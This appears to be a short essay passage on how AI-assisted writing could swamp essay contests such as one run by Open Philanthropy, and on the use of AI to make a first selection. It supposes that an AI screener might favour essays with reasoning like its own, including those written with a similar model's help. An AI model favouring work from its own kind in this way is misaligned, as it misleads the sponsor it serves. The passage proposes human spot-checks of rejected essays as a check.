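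By making essays easier to write, AI could also make it harder for good outsiders to get noticed. If AI assistance had brought Open Philanthropy's contest ten times as many essays, judging them at the rate assumed earlier would have taken one person about two years instead of ten weeks. A sponsor could use an AI system to make the first selection, but the system might favour essays with reasoning similar to its own, including those a similar model had helped write. Before relying on it, the sponsor could have people read a random sample of the rejected essays to see how many good ones it had missed.
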